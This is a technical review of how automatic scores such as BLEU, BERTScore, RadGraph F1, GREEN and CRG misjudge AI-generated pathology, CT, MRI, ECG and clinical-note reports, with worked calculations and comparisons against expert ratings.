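# How automatic scores fail for AI-written pathology, CT, MRI, ECG and clinical-note reports

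## Generated medical reports and how they are scored

In medical report generation, an AI system takes the raw material from an examination or hospital stay, such as a scan, a microscope slide or a recorded consultation, and drafts the text that a clinician would otherwise write from scratch. Only someone trained to read the same material can judge whether the draft is correct, and that person's time is expensive. Developers therefore rank their systems, and sometimes train them, with proxy metrics, which are automatic scores that stand in for clinical correctness. Most of these scores compare the draft with a reference report, which is the clinician's report of the same case.

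Researchers first studied the weaknesses of these scores on chest X-ray reports, which are short and exist in large public collections. AI systems now draft several other kinds of documents, which differ in their input, their length and who relies on them.

| Document | What goes in | What comes out | Rough length | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology report | A whole-slide image: a digital scan of a complete microscope slide, which software divides into thousands of tiles | Tissue, diagnosis, grade, sometimes the results of protein stains (immunohistochemistry) | A line or two for a simple biopsy, a page or more for a removed tumour | The surgeon or oncologist who chooses the treatment |
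| CT or MRI report | A three-dimensional scan, often hundreds of image slices | Findings organ by organ, then a short impression | One to several hundred words | The doctor who ordered the scan |
| ECG interpretation | Voltage traces from electrodes on the skin, usually ten seconds long | Heart rhythm, rate, intervals, signs of damage | A few phrases | An emergency doctor or cardiologist, often within minutes |
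| Visit note | The recording or transcript of a consultation | Complaint, history, examination, assessment, plan | Half a page to two pages | The same clinician at the next visit, and colleagues |
| Discharge summary | The record of a hospital stay: notes, laboratory results, drug orders | Diagnoses, course of treatment, medicines, follow-up | One to several pages | The family doctor and the patient |

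The lengths of these documents vary a good deal between hospitals. Any of them can contain an omission, where the text lacks a fact that the source supports and the reader needs, or a hallucination, where the text states something the source does not support. The source for a visit note or discharge summary is mostly text, so a checker can look a statement up, but checking a report on a slide or scan requires reading the image again.

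How well a draft reads is a poor guide to either kind of error. Clinicians write reports in a narrow, repetitive style that a language model can learn from text alone, without any images. A draft may therefore read exactly like a radiologist's work but not match the patient's scan. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text, has the same limitation. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* points out that a model can have low perplexity, meaning it writes fluently, and still be factually wrong.

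### Scores of shared words

Text-overlap metrics count the words or word sequences that two texts share. In an invented example, the reference reads "no left effusion" (an effusion is a collection of fluid, here around the lung) and the generated text reads "left effusion". The two statements have opposite meanings, but both words of the generated text also appear in the reference.

BLEU comes from machine translation. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, started from precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. They clipped the count, so that a word earns credit no more often than it appears in the reference; without clipping, "the" repeated seven times would have perfect precision against any sentence containing "the". They then did the same for sequences of two, three and four words, took the geometric mean, and multiplied it by a brevity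 penalty (BP), since a very short candidate can reach perfect precision while leaving nearly everything out:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here pₙ is the clipped precision for sequences of n words, wₙ is its weight (normally ¼ for each of the four lengths), c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference. A two-word text contains no three-word sequences, so the example uses only sequences of one and two words. Both words of "left effusion" occur in the reference, and so does the pair, so p₁ = p₂ = 1. The score is therefore equal to the length penalty, e^(1 − 3/2), or about 0.61. This penalizes the false report for being one word short, but not for the change in meaning caused by omitting that word.

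ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision (P) is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the candidate, and recall (R) is its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual score is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). In the example, the shared sequence is "left effusion", P is 1, R is ⅔, and the score is 0.80.

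Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that BLEU ignores recall and that a brevity penalty does not make up for it. Their own score first aligns the two texts word by word, accepting identical words, words with the same stem, and synonyms. It then combines precision and recall with most of the weight on recall, and takes something off when the matched words lie scattered:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

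Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in both texts. "Left effusion" forms one chunk of two words, so the penalty is 0.0625. With an Fmean of 0.69, the score is 0.65.

For comparison, the table adds the reverse error, in which the patient has an effusion but the generated text denies it, and a correct sentence in different words. BLEU again uses sequences of at most two words, and METEOR counts only identical words.

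| Reference | Generated text | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no left effusion | left effusion | No | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| left effusion | no left effusion | No | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| no left effusion | no fluid on the left | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

All three scores rank both false sentences above the true one. METEOR scores the sentence that misses the effusion highest, because it weights recall so heavily that one extra "no" barely lowers the score.

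Three-word sentences exaggerate the effect, and Papineni and colleagues never claimed that BLEU would work on single sentences. They wanted it to match human judgement on average over a whole test set, and they used several references by different translators to even out differences of style. On their test sentences, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. They thought one reference per text could be enough for a large test set, provided that the references did not all come from the same translator. Medical report generation normally has only one reference per report, so even a faultless report will score far below 1. METEOR did not solve the problem of scoring individual texts either, which matters because a doctor acts on one report at a time. When Banerjee and Lavie compared whole translation systems on Chinese data, METEOR's correlation with human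 judgement was 0.96, against 0.82 for BLEU, but sentence by sentence METEOR's correlation was only 0.33.

BERTScore gives credit for words with similar meanings as well as for identical words. A pretrained language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its context. BERTScore matches each word to the closest word in the other text, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and computes precision, recall and F1 from those similarities. "No pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung" can therefore score high even though the only word they share is "no". Plausible but false statements can also score high, because words for opposite findings appear in very similar contexts and so get similar embeddings.

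### Scores of clinical content

Clinical-content metrics compare the clinical claims in the two reports and ignore the wording. The simplest is label F1. A classifier marks each finding on a fixed list as present or absent in each report. Precision is the share of the generated report's positive findings that are also positive in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's positive findings that are also positive in the generated report, and F1 combines them as before. For chest X-rays the list has 14 entries. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a brief review, describes two common classifiers, CheXpert and the later, more accurate CheXbert. It also describes two common versions of the score, one over all 14 entries and one over five main findings: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, oedema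 and pleural effusion. Label F1 correctly gives the invented pair a score of 0 for effusion, because the finding is present in the generated text and absent in the reference. But if the reference reads "left effusion" and the generated text reads "right effusion", the score is 1, because the list has an entry for effusion but none for its side.

RadGraph F1 captures more of each sentence's content. A trained model converts each report into a graph whose nodes are clinical entities (body parts and observations) and whose edges are relations between them, such as the location of an effusion. According to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a node matches if its text and type agree with those of a node in the other graph, an edge matches if its two ends and its type agree, and the score is the average of the node F1 and the edge F1.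 An observation's type records whether it is present or absent, so in the invented pair "left" matches, "effusion" does not, and the node F1 is 0.5. The edge F1 depends on the implementation. If both end nodes must match in type as well as text, the edge F1 is 0 and the total is 0.25. If only the text must match, the edge F1 is 1 and the total is 0.75. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, a software collection of such scores, warn that circulating versions differ on this sort of point.

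Two later scores try to cover more than the chest X-ray. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, trained an entity finder on reports from nine types of imaging. It sorts entities into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, and the negated forms of the last two. Every entity name becomes an embedding, so that "lung" and "pulmonary" lie close together. Each entity in one report then takes its nearest neighbour in the other, and the similarity of the two is

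cos(f, f′) if their types agree, and p × cos(f, f′) if they differ,

where f and f′ are the embeddings and p is a penalty. A weighted average of these similarities, calculated once in each direction and combined by a harmonic mean, gives the score. The weights depend on the types of the two entities. Zhao and colleagues fitted both p and the weights to radiologists' ratings, on the reasoning that agreement about an abnormality matters more than agreement about normal anatomy. Suppose that the entity finder returns "left" and "effusion" as separate entities and that all weights are equal. The invented pair then scores (1 + p)/2, so the shared word "left" alone guarantees at least one half however severe the penalty for the reversed finding.

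The other is GREEN, an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades a text or lists its errors. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and list the differences, then trained a much smaller open model to do the same. The model sorts errors into six kinds: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make, and a missing comparison. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. The score is

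GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

and 0 if no finding matches. Insignificant errors do not enter it. The invented pair has no matched finding and one significant error, so GREEN is 0, provided that the judge reads the two sentences correctly. That proviso holds for every clinical-content metric: the formula can only work with what the classifier, entity finder or judge has extracted.

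### What work on chest X-rays established

Chest X-ray researchers adopted these scores roughly in the order given here, starting with BLEU and ROUGE, and soon found that overlap rewards stock phrasing. Most of a chest X-ray report describes normal findings in much the same words for every patient, so a draft that repeats those words shares most of its text with almost any reference. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model plant errors of rising severity in four reports, then scored the results with nine metrics. A report with one clinically significant error should score lower than one with a few trivial inaccuracies, but all nine metrics scored it higher because the trivial edits had changed more of the text. Four reports is a very small sample, and the test's design partly explains the outcome, but the result still shows how strongly the amount of unchanged text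 affects the score.

Scoring by finding labels removed the dependence on wording, but it largely misses errors of side, size and severity. Li and colleagues tested this with 400 clinician-checked report pairs, altering one aspect of a report at a time, with ten pairs for each kind of dangerous error. The CheXbert label score stayed at 99.9 out of 100 when the location was wrong, 95 when the severity was wrong and 94 when a size or distance was wrong. It fell to 69 for negation errors, since the labels record whether findings are present or absent. BERTScore stayed at about 98 or above for all four. GREEN did best on location, at 67, but gave 84 for wrong sizes, which are not among its six kinds of error. Most of the text in each report was intact, so a high score is not in itself a mistake, but reporting a 3 cm tumour as 8 cm barely changes the score.

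How well automatic scores agree with radiologists varies by score and by test set. The standard collection, ReXVal, contains 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports in which six radiologists counted the errors. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the ReXVal study found BLEU and the label score agreed poorly with the radiologists, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable. On the same pairs, Ostmeier and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.63 for GREEN and 0.47 for RadGraph F1. Xu and colleagues then collected new annotations for 208 reference texts, each with three machine-written candidates. A good score should fall as errors rise, but over all 624 candidates GREEN's correlation with the number of significant errors was only −0.18. RadGraph F1, BERTScore, ROUGE and BLEU showed no reliable relation to the errors, and the CheXbert label score rose slightly with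 them (+0.07), perhaps because a patient with many findings offers both more labels to match and more chances of error. When Xu and colleagues compared only candidates for the same patient, BLEU and BERTScore tracked the errors weakly, and the label score was among the best at detecting omissions (−0.50). None of the three best scores correlated reliably with errors of location or severity. GREEN performed best overall, but Justin Xu and Jean-Benoit Delbrouck, who worked on this comparison, had also helped to build GREEN.

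Part of the unevenness comes from disagreement among the radiologists. On ReXVal, they differed from one another by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report, and GREEN's correlation of 0.63 is near the top of the range between radiologists (0.48 to 0.64). Li and colleagues analysed the same annotations by type of error and found correlations between radiologists of 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and close to zero for many types of insignificant errors. A score that closely matches these counts is therefore matching a rather imprecise reference, and Ostmeier and colleagues themselves caution that new scores may overfit to this one collection.

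Nearly all of this evidence comes from chest X-ray reports, but the scores are also used on other kinds of report. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) notes that CT reports are denser than X-ray reports, with a wider vocabulary and many measurements, yet CT studies still use scores built around X-ray vocabulary. CRG, a label-based score designed for CT, is an exception. In pathology, *HARE* (2025) adapts RaTEScore's approach to diagnoses and protein stains. Some of the known weaknesses should recur wherever the same formulas are used, since a missing "no" lowers a BLEU score as little in a pathology report as in an X-ray report. But chest X-ray reports contain no tumour grades, intervals in milliseconds or lists of medicines to take home, so tests on them can't show how a score treats errors in those. We still need to find out which weaknesses recur in other kinds of report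 and which occur only there.

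## What the scoring formulas imply for long, multi-organ reports

A chest CT report is several times as long as a chest X-ray report and covers organs that an X-ray barely shows. Some of the effect of this added length and coverage on a score follows from the score's formula. Values marked "calculated" come from arithmetic on published formulas and counts, not from measurements on real reports.

### One missing sentence

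Suppose a system reproduces the clinician's report word for word but omits the last sentence, a ten-word sentence that mentions a tumour. BLEU's precisions are all 1, so only the brevity penalty lowers the score. If the full report has 40 words, the penalty is e^(1 − 40/30), or about 0.72. If it has 300 words, the penalty is e^(1 − 300/290), or about 0.97.

Scores that count facts follow the same pattern. Fact recall is the share of the reference's facts that also appear in the generated report. If the reference has n findings and the generated report omits one, recall is (n − 1)/n. GREEN has the same value if the judge counts the omission as one significant error, because the report then has n − 1 matched findings and one error.

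| Score (calculated) | Short report, one omission | Long report, one omission |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (40 or 300 words) | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| METEOR (40 or 300 words) | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L (40 or 300 words) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Fact recall (12 or 60 findings) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GREEN (12 or 60 findings) | 0.92 | 0.98 |

All five scores depend on the share of the report that is missing. A report missing five of 60 findings could get the same fact recall as a report missing one of 12.

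Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the score. It fairly measures how much of the text is right, since the longer report does contain more correct statements. But a missed tumour harms the patient just as much when the same report correctly describes a normal spleen. The formula also shows only how much a single omission lowers the score. If omissions increase in proportion to report length, scores will fall just as far on CT as on X-rays. Only checking reports against their sources can show how much systems leave out, as researchers have done for discharge summaries and visit notes.

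An omission affects BLEU even less when the score is calculated over a whole test set. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) explains that BLEU adds up the lengths of all the texts before applying the brevity penalty, to leave some freedom in individual sentences. If one report in a set of 1,000 lacks ten words, and each should have 300, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.99997 (calculated). If half the reports are ten words too short and the other half ten words too long, there is no brevity penalty.

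GREEN's score also depends on what the judge counts. Ostmeier and colleagues produced its training data with a contradictory prompt, which instructs the model to list missing findings and then to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. A judge that followed the second instruction literally would ignore the missing tumour and give both reports a score of 1. GREEN does list missing findings in practice, but we can't determine how consistently from the formula.

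Real drafts also contain many errors at once, which makes one more omission harder to detect from the score. In Ostmeier and colleagues' chest X-ray test set, the average pair of reports had 2.07 matched findings and 3.1 significant errors. In 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, the averages were 8.56 and 9.19. Turning one matched finding into a missed one lowers GREEN by 1/(matched findings + significant errors), which is about 0.19 for the average X-ray pair and 0.06 for the average CT pair (calculated). The GREEN model's scores were off by 0.08 on average for X-rays and by 0.21 for abdominal CT, or 0.17 after further training on other types of scan. A single omission therefore changes the score by more than the model's average error on X-ray reports, but by only about a third of its average error on CT reports, even after the further training. The CT figures come from a small sample, all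 from one hospital.

### Findings that are not on the list

Label F1 can miss an omission entirely, whatever the report's length. The usual benchmark for CT is CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans and their reports, whose classifier, or labeller, covers 18 findings. *DiffVP* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists all 18, and the table sorts them by body region.

| Region | CT-RATE labels |
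|---|---|
| Lungs | Emphysema, atelectasis, nodule, opacity, consolidation, fibrotic sequela (scarring), mosaic attenuation (patchy density), interlobular septal thickening |
| Airways | Bronchiectasis (widened airways), peribronchial thickening |
| Pleura (lining of the lungs) | Pleural effusion |
| Heart and blood vessels | Cardiomegaly, pericardial effusion, coronary artery calcification, arterial wall calcification |
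| Lymph nodes | Lymphadenopathy (enlarged nodes) |
| Oesophagus and stomach | Hiatal hernia |
| Anywhere | Medical material, such as tubes and implants |
| Bones, breasts, thyroid, liver, kidneys, adrenal glands | None |

The reports cover much more than the labels do. Tian and colleagues used a version of the collection that divides each report into ten regions. Four of these (bones, breasts, thyroid and abdomen) have no label of their own, except for the hernia label, which involves the stomach.

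For each label, F1 can also be written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of findings in both reports, FP (false positives) is the number only in the generated report, and FN (false negatives) is the number only in the reference. A sentence about the liver changes none of these counts, whether it is correct, missing or invented.

In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, the clinician's report describes a fatty liver and several lung nodules, the largest 4.6 mm across. A comparison system missed both and called the upper abdominal organs normal, but label F1 would penalize it only for the nodules. If it had found the nodules, its label F1 on the quoted passage would have been perfect, whether it called the liver normal or invented a liver tumour.

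RAD-ChestCT, another collection of chest CT scans, has 84 abnormality labels, which gives some idea of how much CT-RATE's 18 leave out. According to *Med3D-R1* (2026), researchers map 27 of the 84 onto CT-RATE's 18, which leaves 57, or about two thirds, with no counterpart (calculated). The share of findings that go unscored in real reports may be smaller, because the unmatched labels may be rare.

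A system can also score well on label F1 by writing about little except the listed findings. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, describe CT-AGRG, which first predicts the 18 labels and then writes one sentence for each finding it predicts. Its label F1 is 0.50, while CT-CHAT, a general question-answering model for chest CT, scores 0.18. CT-AGRG may well be better at recognizing those 18 findings. But its design gives it no way to select a finding outside the list, such as a fractured rib, and label F1 doesn't measure whether a system can report one.

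Lists also differ in how they treat findings that a report does not mention. The CT-RATE labeller marks these as absent, so a report that does not mention the pleura gets the same labels as one that states there is no effusion. A 30-finding list for abdominal CT, released with the Merlin model, separates "explicitly absent" from "not mentioned". Myronenko and colleagues explain that the standard test on that list leaves out unmentioned findings. This avoids treating them as normal, but the score then covers fewer findings per patient.

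### Credit for normal findings

Most patients have only a few of the findings on any list, so a score that rewards correct negatives can be high for a system that detects almost nothing. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2025), in *CRG Score*, published the counts needed to check this. They tested four report-writing models on 3,039 CT-RATE volumes with 18 labels each, which gives 54,702 decisions per model, of which 10,535 should be positive and 44,167 negative. These decisions are not independent, because the volumes come from only 1,564 examinations, and Myronenko and colleagues note that different reconstructions of one examination share the same report and labels.

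Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. A program that called every scan normal would get all 44,167 negatives right and all 10,535 positives wrong, for an accuracy of 44,167/54,702, or 0.807.

| System | Findings reported correctly (TP) | Findings missed (FN) | False alarms (FP) | Accuracy (calculated) | F1, all labels pooled (calculated) | CRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFM | 550 | 9,985 | 1,766 | 0.785 | 0.09 | 0.335 |
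| CT2Rep | 1,561 | 8,974 | 1,804 | 0.803 | 0.22 | 0.359 |
| CT-CHAT | 2,224 | 8,311 | 3,081 | 0.792 | 0.28 | 0.368 |
| Merlin | 1,504 | 9,031 | 2,694 | 0.786 | 0.20 | 0.352 |
| Every scan normal | 0 | 10,535 | 0 | 0.807 | 0 | 0.333 |
| All 18 findings in every scan | 10,535 | 0 | 44,167 | 0.193 | 0.32 | 0.333 |

All four models score below the program that never reports anything, which has an accuracy of 0.807. Compared with that program, a model gains one correct decision for each finding it reports correctly and loses one for each false alarm, so it scores higher only if it has more correct findings than false alarms, and none of the four does. Hamamci and colleagues print an accuracy of 0.812 for CT2Rep, which would put it slightly above the program, but their own counts give 0.803. RadFM, CT-CHAT and Merlin fall below 0.807 whether we use the printed accuracies or calculate them from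 the counts.

The paper's table also contradicts its text, which describes RadFM as having high precision and CT2Rep and CT-CHAT as having high recall. In the table, RadFM has the lowest precision of the four models (0.17), and CT2Rep and CT-CHAT have recalls of 0.13 and 0.16. Even CT-CHAT, which found the most positive labels, missed 79% of them.

Accuracy becomes less informative as the list of findings grows to cover more organs. If the list had 60 findings and the average patient had five of them, calling every scan normal would give an accuracy of 0.92 (calculated).

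F1 as defined above doesn't have this problem, because it ignores correct negatives. But it can reward reporting too many findings. The last row of the table shows that reporting all 18 findings in every patient gives a higher pooled F1 than any of the four models. Some studies use a version of F1 that does count correct negatives. CT-CLIP, a classifier released with CT-RATE, has a published average F1 of 0.71. Myronenko and colleagues point out that this figure averages the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent", weighted by how common each is. When they retested the model, its F1 for "present" alone was 0.40, although they also used a fixed decision threshold and a slightly corrected test set. With the label counts in the CRG paper, calling every scan normal would give a weighted F1 of at least 0.72 (calculated), slightly above the published result.

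Normal statements can raise GREEN in much the same way. In a sample answer from Ostmeier and colleagues' training data, the generated report puts a lung infiltrate in the wrong place. The judge counts one error and three matched findings, two of which are normal statements ("Costophrenic sinuses are clear" and "No other notable findings"). GREEN is 3/4, but it would be 1/2 if only abnormal findings counted. The effect can be larger in long reports. Suppose that 50 of a report's 60 findings are normal and a system misses half of the ten abnormal ones. If the judge counts every normal statement as a match, GREEN is still 55/60, or 0.92 (calculated).

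### How CRG sets its floor

Hamamci and colleagues designed CRG so that neither of the two trivial strategies, reporting nothing and reporting everything, would pay off. They start from a raw score:

s = g × TP − m × FN − f × FP

The gain for a correct finding is g, the penalty for a missed finding is m, and the penalty for a false alarm is f. There are T decisions in total, and A of them should be positive.

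1. An empty report misses all A findings, so s = −mA.
2. An exhaustive report finds all A but raises T − A false alarms, so s = gA − f(T − A).
3. Making the two equal gives (g + m)/f = (T − A)/A.
4. One equation can't fix three weights. Hamamci and colleagues set f to 1 and assume that finding an abnormality is worth as much as missing it costs, so that g = m = (T − A)/2A. On the CT-RATE counts this is 44,167/21,070, or about 2.096.
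5. A perfect report finds everything and raises no false alarms, so the highest possible raw score is S = gA = (T − A)/2.
6. The final score is CRG = S/(2S − s).

A perfect report has s = S and scores 1. An empty report has s = −S and scores S/3S, or 1/3. An exhaustive report also scores 1/3, because s = S − 2S = −S. For CT-CHAT, s = 2.096 × (2,224 − 8,311) − 3,081, or about −15,840. With S = 22,083.5, this gives the published CRG of 0.368.

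The formula also has a simpler form, which the paper does not give. Let J be the share of real findings that a system reports minus the share of absent findings that it reports by mistake:

J = TP/A − FP/(T − A)

Substituting the weights from step 4 gives CRG = 1/(3 − 2J). A J of 0 means the reports carry no information about which findings are present, and 1 means they are perfect. J is 0.14 for CT-CHAT (0.211 − 0.070), 0.11 for CT2Rep, 0.08 for Merlin and 0.01 for RadFM.

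In this form, the scale effectively starts at 0.333, so the published scores of 0.335 to 0.368 are all close to the floor, and RadFM scores almost the same as an empty report. The formula also compresses differences near the floor, and a system halfway between useless and perfect (J = 0.5) scores only 0.5. Later systems score well above the floor. Myronenko and colleagues list 0.370 for BTB3D, 0.437 for CT-SSG and 0.514 for their own NV-Reason-CT, which correspond to J values of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.53 (calculated). Their test set was slightly different because they had removed 37 volumes, mostly head scans.

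Hamamci and colleagues describe CRG as ignoring correct negatives, but these still affect the score through J, since T − A includes them. CRG removes the extra weight that negatives get from being so numerous. On any one test set, it ranks systems in the same order as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a system gets right.

A system can score more than 1/3 without looking at the scan, because some of the 18 findings are much more common than others. If one finding occurred in half of all scans, a program that reported only that finding for every patient would score 0.360 (calculated), about the same as CT2Rep. Adding a finding to every report raises CRG if the finding is more common than the average label, which on these counts means present in more than 19% of scans.

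The weight CRG gives a miss relative to a false alarm also changes with the label list. On CT-RATE, turning a missed finding into a correct one raises the raw score by 2 × 2.096, which offsets about four false alarms. With 60 labels and five findings per patient, it would offset 11 (calculated). A longer list that covers more organs with rarer findings would therefore make each false alarm count less relative to a miss, without any clinical judgement that it should. CRG can include the side or type of a finding, but Hamamci and colleagues tested it only on the 18 yes-or-no labels, so their results have the same gaps for the liver and bones as label F1.

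The formula takes the labels as given, but they can be wrong. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-5.4 relabelled CT-RATE's 24,446 unique reports for comparison with the original labels. The formula also can't show whether clinicians would consider a report with a higher CRG better, and when Sharma and colleagues tested this, CRG did not match the experts' judgments.

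## Tests with reworded and deliberately corrupted CT reports

Arithmetic can predict how a score should respond to an error, but not how well the extractor or judge behind the score reads real CT reports. Researchers test this by changing reports in known ways. The score should stay the same when they reword a report without changing the facts, and fall when they deliberately add an error. They can also compare the scores with experts' ratings of the same reports.

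Sharma and colleagues did all three in CTest-Metric, using chest CT reports from CT-RATE. They built seven report generators that differ in their language model or in how it was trained. All seven use the same image encoder, CT-CLIP, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Sharma and colleagues then tested eight metrics: BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, RaTEScore, GREEN and CRG.

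### Rewording

In the first test, a separate language model (LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion parameters) rephrased the generated reports, with instructions to keep the clinical content. The reference reports stayed the same. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the metric and the generator. RadGraph F1 varied even more, from a fall of 42% to a rise of 69%. GREEN and CRG changed least.

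RadGraph F1 is supposed to measure content, but it matches findings by their text, so a synonym can count as a mismatch. The rise of 69% is harder to explain, though a small change in a low score can look large as a percentage. *CT-FineBench* (Yuan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found RadGraph F1 values between 0.02 and 0.22 for three other generators on CT-RATE. From a starting score of 0.05, a rise of 69% is only about 0.03 (calculated).

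Percentages have the opposite effect on CRG, because a report with no findings still scores 1/3. CT-CHAT's published CRG is 0.368. If rewording destroyed all the information in its reports about which findings are present, its CRG would fall by only 9% (calculated). CRG's small change is therefore weak evidence that the labeller understood the reworded reports.

Sharma and colleagues also had no independent check that the rephrased reports kept the same facts, so some of the score changes could be justified. A stronger language model can apparently rephrase reports reliably without changing the facts. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite CT reports in different styles, and planted no errors in 16 of them. Radiologists read each of the 16 twice and found three errors in total, none clinically significant.

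### Planted errors

In the second test, a language model put one, two or many errors into the clinicians' own reports, and Sharma and colleagues scored the corrupted reports against the originals. One error lowered GREEN by 0.08 and RadGraph F1 by 0.09. Two errors lowered them by 0.13 and 0.16, respectively. With many errors, GREEN fell by 0.61 and RadGraph F1 by 0.40, but BERTScore fell by only about 0.02.

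GREEN's fall after one error is about what its formula predicts for a report with 12 findings (calculated). By the same formula, a fall of 0.61 means that errors made up about 61% of everything the judge counted. A useful score should reflect that such a report is mostly wrong. But an accurate report with left and right swapped once is more likely to mislead a doctor, and that error lowers the GREEN score by less than a tenth.

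BERTScore's fall of 0.02 looks slightly less negligible when compared with the range of scores seen in practice. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on CT-RATE, RadFM scored 0.81, although its reports carry almost no information about which of the 18 findings are present. If useful scores start at about 0.8, a fall of 0.02 is roughly a tenth of the range (calculated), which is still a very weak response to a report full of errors.

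The planted errors were mainly wrong sides and reversed negations, so this test provides little evidence about omissions or wrong measurements. Nobody independently checked these edits either. Such a check matters because planted errors can be less serious than intended. Corbière and colleagues intended all of theirs to be clinically significant, but radiologists who didn't know this rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. Many were invented findings that would have been harmless.

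Yuan and colleagues covered some of the missing error types using chest reports from CT-RATE and abdominal reports from the Merlin collection. A language model reworded one set of reports without changing the facts. In a second set, it changed details such as location or size but kept the wording as close to the original as possible. The table compares both sets with reports that AI systems generated from the scans.

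| Score | Chest: correct, reworded | Chest: planted errors | Chest: generated by CT-CHAT | Abdomen: correct, reworded | Abdomen: planted errors | Abdomen: generated by Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (one- and two-word sequences) | 0.280 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.605 | 0.090 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.343 | 0.753 | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.701 | 0.274 |
| BERTScore | 0.895 | 0.950 | 0.875 | 0.882 | 0.933 | 0.850 |
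| RadGraph F1 | 0.222 | 0.429 | 0.215 | 0.533 | 0.634 | 0.187 |
| RaTEScore | 0.773 | 0.762 | 0.652 | 0.812 | 0.800 | 0.649 |
| GREEN | 0.561 | 0.192 | 0.358 | 0.176 | 0.013 | 0.302 |
| CT-FineBench | 0.745 | 0.391 | 0.158 | 0.869 | 0.456 | 0.224 |

BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 give higher scores to the corrupted reports than to the correct ones, and RaTEScore gives the two nearly the same scores. On chest CT, BLEU and ROUGE-L also score CT-CHAT's reports slightly higher than reworded versions of the clinicians' own findings.

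Of the six established scores, only GREEN is clearly higher for the correct reports in both regions. But a correct abdominal report scores 0.176 on GREEN after rewording, well below the 0.302 for reports generated by Merlin. A developer who relied on GREEN for abdominal CT could therefore choose a system that makes mistakes but uses familiar phrasing over an accurate one that words its reports differently.

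This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues' finding that GREEN is robust to rewording. The results may differ because the tests reworded different texts. Rephrasing a generated report removes few exact matches because its wording already differs from the reference, whereas rephrasing the reference itself removes nearly all of them, so the judge must match every finding to a differently worded version.

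CT-FineBench, which Yuan and colleagues designed, separates the reworded reports from the corrupted ones much better than most of the other scores. It turns the reference into questions about details such as the diameter of a nodule, and a language model looks for the answers in the generated report. But the test favours CT-FineBench, because the planted errors change the kind of detail its questions cover. CT-FineBench also can't penalize an invented finding unrelated to anything in the reference, because no question covers it.

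### Agreement with experts

For their third test, Sharma and colleagues calculated all eight scores for each patient and put them on a common scale. For each generator, they picked the 25 cases where the scores disagreed most, 175 in total. Two clinical reviewers took part, and ambiguous cases got a second opinion. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if a score ranks the reports exactly as the reviewers do and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

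Two other groups compared scores with expert judgments without selecting cases for disagreement. Yuan and colleagues drew 100 generated reports at random for each body region, and two experts independently rated their factual accuracy out of ten. Corbière and colleagues took 50 chest and 50 abdominal CT reports and made three altered copies of each, each with zero to seven planted errors. Two of four radiologists read each copy and listed the errors they found, without knowing which errors were in it. Corbière and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which compares reports in pairs and usually gives lower values than Spearman's. A Spearman correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 if both quantities are normally distributed (calculated).

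| Study | Reports | Correlation | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 175 chest, chosen for disagreement | Spearman | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 100 chest, random | Spearman | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 100 abdominal, random | Spearman | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Corbière and colleagues | 300 altered copies, chest and abdominal | Kendall, with total errors | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

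GREEN's correlation of 0.70 is the outlier. Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 on reports from the same chest collection. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% interval around 0.09 is roughly −0.11 to 0.28 (calculated).

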